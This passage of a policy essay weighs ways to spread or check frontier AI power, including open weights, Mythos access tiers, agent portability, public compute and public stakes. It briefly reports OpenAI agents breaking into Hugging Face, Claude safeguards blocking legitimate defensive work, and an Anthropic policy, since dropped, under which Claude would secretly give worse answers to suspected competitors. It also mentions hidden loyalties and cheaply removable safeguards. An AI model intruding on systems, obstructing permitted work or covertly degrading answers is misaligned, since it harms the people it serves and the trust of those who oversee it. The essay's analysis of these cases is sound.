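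This protection would be weak if the chips, weights and staff were all in one country, because the host government could take over the buildings and its allies could do little except protest. A US-led project would face this problem from the start. The members would also lose the check that rival developers now provide. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed, the Pentagon could turn to other developers and Anthropic to other customers. A government that controlled the only frontier project would not need to persuade any company to accept its terms.

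The case for the project also depends partly on training being expensive and visible. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on more compute, and says that the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training changed this. In 2024 he expected training to become too expensive for any startup. Anthropic, then three years old, has since committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, so private companies can evidently pay for far more than he expected. The more serious problem is that inspectors could miss a model trained with little compute, as they might have missed Kimi K2.5. The governments would then have given up competition among known developers without being sure that theirs was the only project left.

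## Proposals to distribute capability

Governments and companies could give more people a share of what frontier developers have, instead of restraining those developers or merging them into one project. They could share the model itself, access to it, the means to build one, or the income from it. Each of these can reach millions of people while the other three stay with a few companies. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3, but very few people have enough chips to run them. A bank can use Claude Mythos every day without having a copy of it. A university can get time on a public supercomputer that is far too small to train a competing model. A citizen could collect dividends from an AI company without having a vote.

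| What spreads | What people get | Who keeps power over them | What a government needs to know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Weights that nobody can take back | Data center owners, and whoever trains the next model | How dangerous the weights are, how far they trail internal models, and who can run them |
| Access | Use of a model on someone else's machines | The developer, and governments that can tell it whom to serve | Who has which version, with which safeguards, and who approved them |
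| The means to build | Chips, data and research staff | Chip suppliers, and whoever allocates the computing time | How much compute private developers use for research |
| Income | Dividends, shares or gifts | Whoever has the votes | Who has the votes and who gets the profits |

### The open-weights letter

The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released its weights eleven days later. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models in the company's tests. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reported that White House officials accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips and of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The Trump administration was reportedly reconsidering a ban on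 Chinese models.

Twenty-five companies and organizations led by Nvidia published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on July 24. They urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models, arguing that these models create competition, let customers avoid dependence on one supplier, and give defenders the same tools as attackers. They also warned that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

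Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By August 3 there were more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and Hugging Face hosts the downloads. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft does sell access to OpenAI's. It is harder to explain by commercial interest why Google and OpenAI signed, because they depend on closed models. But they risked little by signing, since the letter did not commit anyone to releasing weights.

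### Why Anthropic did not sign

According to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, David Sacks suggested that Anthropic was lobbying to hobble Chinese competitors. Amodei denied this in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing beyond the compute needed to run them.

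He was mainly worried that an authoritarian government might build stronger AI than the United States has. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so restrictions on published weights would not help. He also worried that people could use a powerful model for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights might make such attacks more likely, but that banning US businesses from using open weights would not stop criminals.

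Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He argued that in biology, an attacker might quickly produce a dangerous virus, while a defense could take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

Two of these measures would affect concentration whatever Amodei's motives are. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and he thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, stopping distillation would widen that gap and leave closed developers, including Anthropic, with more power.

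### What open weights can check

Open weights protect users from being cut off. When a US order made Anthropic suspend its newest models in June 2026, foreign customers could not keep using them. No government could have cut off people who had already downloaded Kimi K3's weights.

Hugging Face needed that independence when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The company first tried to analyze the attack with Claude Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not identify its work as defensive, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Hugging Face contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai). The company signed the letter and profits from open models, but its experience is still a good example of a closed model's safeguards obstructing a defender.

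A newer Zhipu model is also one of the best arguments against distributing capability. After a seven-month investigation of Chinese models, the Republican chairs of two congressional committees reported in November that a US frontier developer had found this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview (House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China, 2026). Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The chairs also describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

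Not every large open-weight model is this dangerous. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that a UK test found Kimi K3's hacking ability far behind the frontier. That supports testing each model before its release rather than treating all open weights alike. The cases of Hugging Face and the Korean banks cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

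Open weights would do less to stop a small group from seizing power with AI. They reduce exclusive access, but the group could still have a stronger internal model. Open weights also let users train away a model's refusal to help with a coup. They help researchers look for a hidden loyalty in the model, but the training data would help more, and Moonshot has not released all of it.

### Cheap to adopt, expensive to run

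American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of US requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This is a poor estimate of the whole market because OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to switch models, and the figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines. Uren also reports that US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a short piece of text).

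The committee chairs fear that China is using low prices to make the rest of the world dependent on its models. They compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion program to replace. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a business can keep using weights it has downloaded even if relations with China break down. The coding company Cursor, which built a model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, has told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models. Cursor is in a better position to do this than most companies, though, because its owner, SpaceX, develops its own models.

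The risk of dependence is greater for updates and hosting. China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Kimi K3's license also requires businesses that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. So the companies best placed to serve the model to many people need Moonshot's permission.

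They also need far more chips than a single copy requires. Suppose that a country wanted to give 100 million people 100,000 tokens each a day. For each token, Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each of these takes about two operations. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, the country would need

$$\frac{10^8 \times 10^5 \times 2 \times 1.04 \times 10^{11}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 86{,}400} \approx 60{,}000$$

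The true number of H100s would be higher, because chips are usually less efficient when generating text and because demand has peaks. Most organizations would therefore rent the capacity, often from the hyperscalers that already own 71% of the world's AI compute.

### Who gets Mythos

A developer can instead keep the weights and choose who uses the model. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, through a program for finding and fixing flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom) also supply Anthropic with chips or data centers. Anthropic gave access to over 40 more organizations and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

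In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners, a successful attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and people would probably need such capabilities. The roughly 200 participants were therefore at most about one in a thousand of those who would need them.

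The program's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. When a partner fixes one, everyone who uses its software benefits, including people who could never get access to Mythos.

The US government made some of the decisions about who could use Anthropic's models. After the June suspension, the Trump administration cleared more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees (Park, *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency got access only in September, more than three months after Anthropic proposed it, and did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute was also left out of testing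 Mythos 5.1, though it tested the next version. This was the first such exclusion for an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second program and created three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

| Tier | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Target time for a decision |
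|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Organizations whose staff test systems by attacking them | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None, because the US government takes part in each review |

The Defense tier gives much broader access than Glasswing did, and its requirements are public. But members cannot pass the capability on. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models for clients and cannot yet sell a product that lets customers prompt them. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation of its policies.

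Selective release spreads the security benefits of a model but gives more power to whoever chooses the recipients. A company that hopes to receive the next version may hesitate to criticize Anthropic, and a foreign government has to persuade Washington as well as Anthropic. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, calls this a "permissioned frontier". His example is an Anthropic policy under which Claude could secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

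The case for selective release is strongest when the restricted period is brief. Defenders had about five months with Mythos Preview before Zhipu's model reportedly matched its ability to build attack tools. To judge whether Anthropic used that time fairly, an outsider would need a list of who had access to each version, who applied and was refused, and which decisions the government made.

### Several suppliers, and agents people can leave

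Customers have more power over a developer if they can switch to a competitor. If switching would cost a company $1 million and it plans two years ahead, its current supplier can charge up to $500,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching saves money. Cutting the cost of switching to $100,000 lowers that margin to $50,000 a year. The OECD notes that the productivity gains people expect from AI require broad access to good tools, which depends partly on users being able to switch cheaply.

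Large customers can sign contracts with several developers, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic. This protects them if one company fails or changes its terms, but protects them less if all the suppliers depend on the same government or chipmaker. A European bank that has contracts with three American developers could lose access to all three because of a single export order. To know how independent its suppliers are, the bank would have to check each one's data centers, owners and legal obligations.

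Switching is harder when the product is an AI agent that knows a person's habits and can use their email, calendar and bank account. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that such agents will be much harder to leave than chatbots. Google, Meta and Microsoft are already bundling agents with products that people use every day.

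In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI assistants. The Hacker News' *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (2026) reports that rivals will be able to use the microphone, camera and screen contents with the user's consent, and operate other apps in the background. Google has until August 2027 to comply with most of the order.

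Google will keep some influence over which assistants get access. Five of the features are available only to assistants that outside bodies have certified. Google cannot revoke an assistant's certificate, but it approves the certifiers and can remove them. Its terms must be reasonable and non-discriminatory, and it must clear changes with the Commission.

Giving rival AI apps equal access to a platform involves a tradeoff with security. Google said the EU's order could undermine "vital privacy and security guardrails", according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026). Apple kept its new Siri AI out of the EU over similar rules, which it said would give any AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device. Both companies would also lose an advantage over their competitors, so regulators should test these claims.

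Opening a phone to competing agents does not let users move their current agent's memory to a competitor. According to *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI*, the EU's Digital Markets Act would require an agent's data to be portable only if the Commission designated the agent itself. In *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated*, FitzGerald wants users to have a right to export memories, chat histories and files in standard formats. Regulators would need to know which data keeps users from switching agents, and which companies control both an agent and the device it runs on.

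Even perfect portability would leave the frontier developers in control of their internal models. If a user moves from an agent built on Gemini to one built on Claude, Google loses a customer, but the same people there still decide what its strongest model does.

### Public computers

Outsiders need compute to build a competing model, and governments offer some of it to researchers. Since 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on computers belonging to agencies and companies. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the full program over six years. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every 24 days.

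Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each with the same rated speed as an H100. In 2025, the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The European Commission has proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In the table, each of these newer chips counts as 2.3 H100s.

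| Computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 |
| Solstice, as planned | 230,000 |
| Five EU gigafactories, as planned | 1.15 million |
| OpenAI's use at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million |
| Google's holdings at the end of 2025 | 5 million |

All five gigafactories together would have less compute than OpenAI was using before the end of 2025. Google received more than that in new chips from Broadcom every eight weeks in the third quarter of 2026. The public machines also have many users. JUPITER would need about four months to perform $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, and scientists could not use it for anything else during that time.

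These programs are therefore too small to create a public rival to the largest developers, but they could still help check those developers' work. University researchers could study open-weight models, search for hidden loyalties, and develop tests that regulators could use on closed models. Some might also find more efficient training methods, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5.

Konwinski proposes a "research commons" that would combine public and philanthropic money with frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He accepts that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, and hopes that having less money would push researchers toward ideas those laboratories overlook. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the House committee chairs recommend something similar for American open-weight models, with public compute, shared testing facilities,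 and lawful access to frontier models for training. Access to frontier models could matter as much as compute, but closed developers might resist helping to train their competitors.

People who have access to compute might still lack agents that serve them. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues that they also need capable models that no platform owns, open standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

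A public compute program can create a new gatekeeper, because whoever allocates time on the machine decides which research can use it. Nvidia, whose letter called for wider access to compute, would probably sell many of the chips. Governments also need to know how much private compute goes to research. Comparing a public machine with Google's whole fleet makes the public machine look too small, because Google uses only some of its chips for research.

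### Dividends, public stakes and gifts

If AI makes a few companies extremely rich, a government could tax their profits or buy their shares and distribute the income. Alaska does this with oil money, through a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend. A similar fund that owned 10% of Anthropic at its listing value of $1.1 trillion would have held $110 billion, or about $320 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $13 a year. Stakes in more companies would add to this, but the payments would become large only if the companies grew enormously.

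Such payments would give residents no say in the companies, and even a big public stake might not give the government one. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and a public fund buys half of the remaining shares, which have one vote each. The fund then gets 45% of the profits but only 24% of the votes, while the founder has 53%.

Two US deals from 2025 show how differently a government can design its stake in a company. In August, the government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, with no board seat and a commitment to vote with the board on most matters. This gave it a financial interest but little control. In June, it had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which pays no dividends but lets it veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A government that wanted to limit a frontier developer's power would need similar veto rights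 over decisions about models.

A public stake can also weaken oversight. A government that depends on dividends from an AI company has a reason not to delay the company's next model, and a government with a veto could use it to demand favors. Legislators would need to know who directs the government's votes as well as how many it has.

Founders can share their wealth without a government. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of theirs. If they gave away 80% of their ordinary shares after the company's listing, their combined votes would fall from 61.3% to

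$$50.1\% + 0.2 \times 7 \times 1.6\% \approx 52.3\%$$

Their special share would still give them a majority. Their votes might fall even less, since Amodei has already kept the right to vote shares that belong to charitable funds. The donors also choose which causes receive the money and when, which could increase their influence outside the company.

The OpenAI Foundation has both income and control, but its control comes from its right to appoint directors, not from its equity. Anyone judging a plan to share AI wealth would therefore need to read the company's charter and voting agreements.
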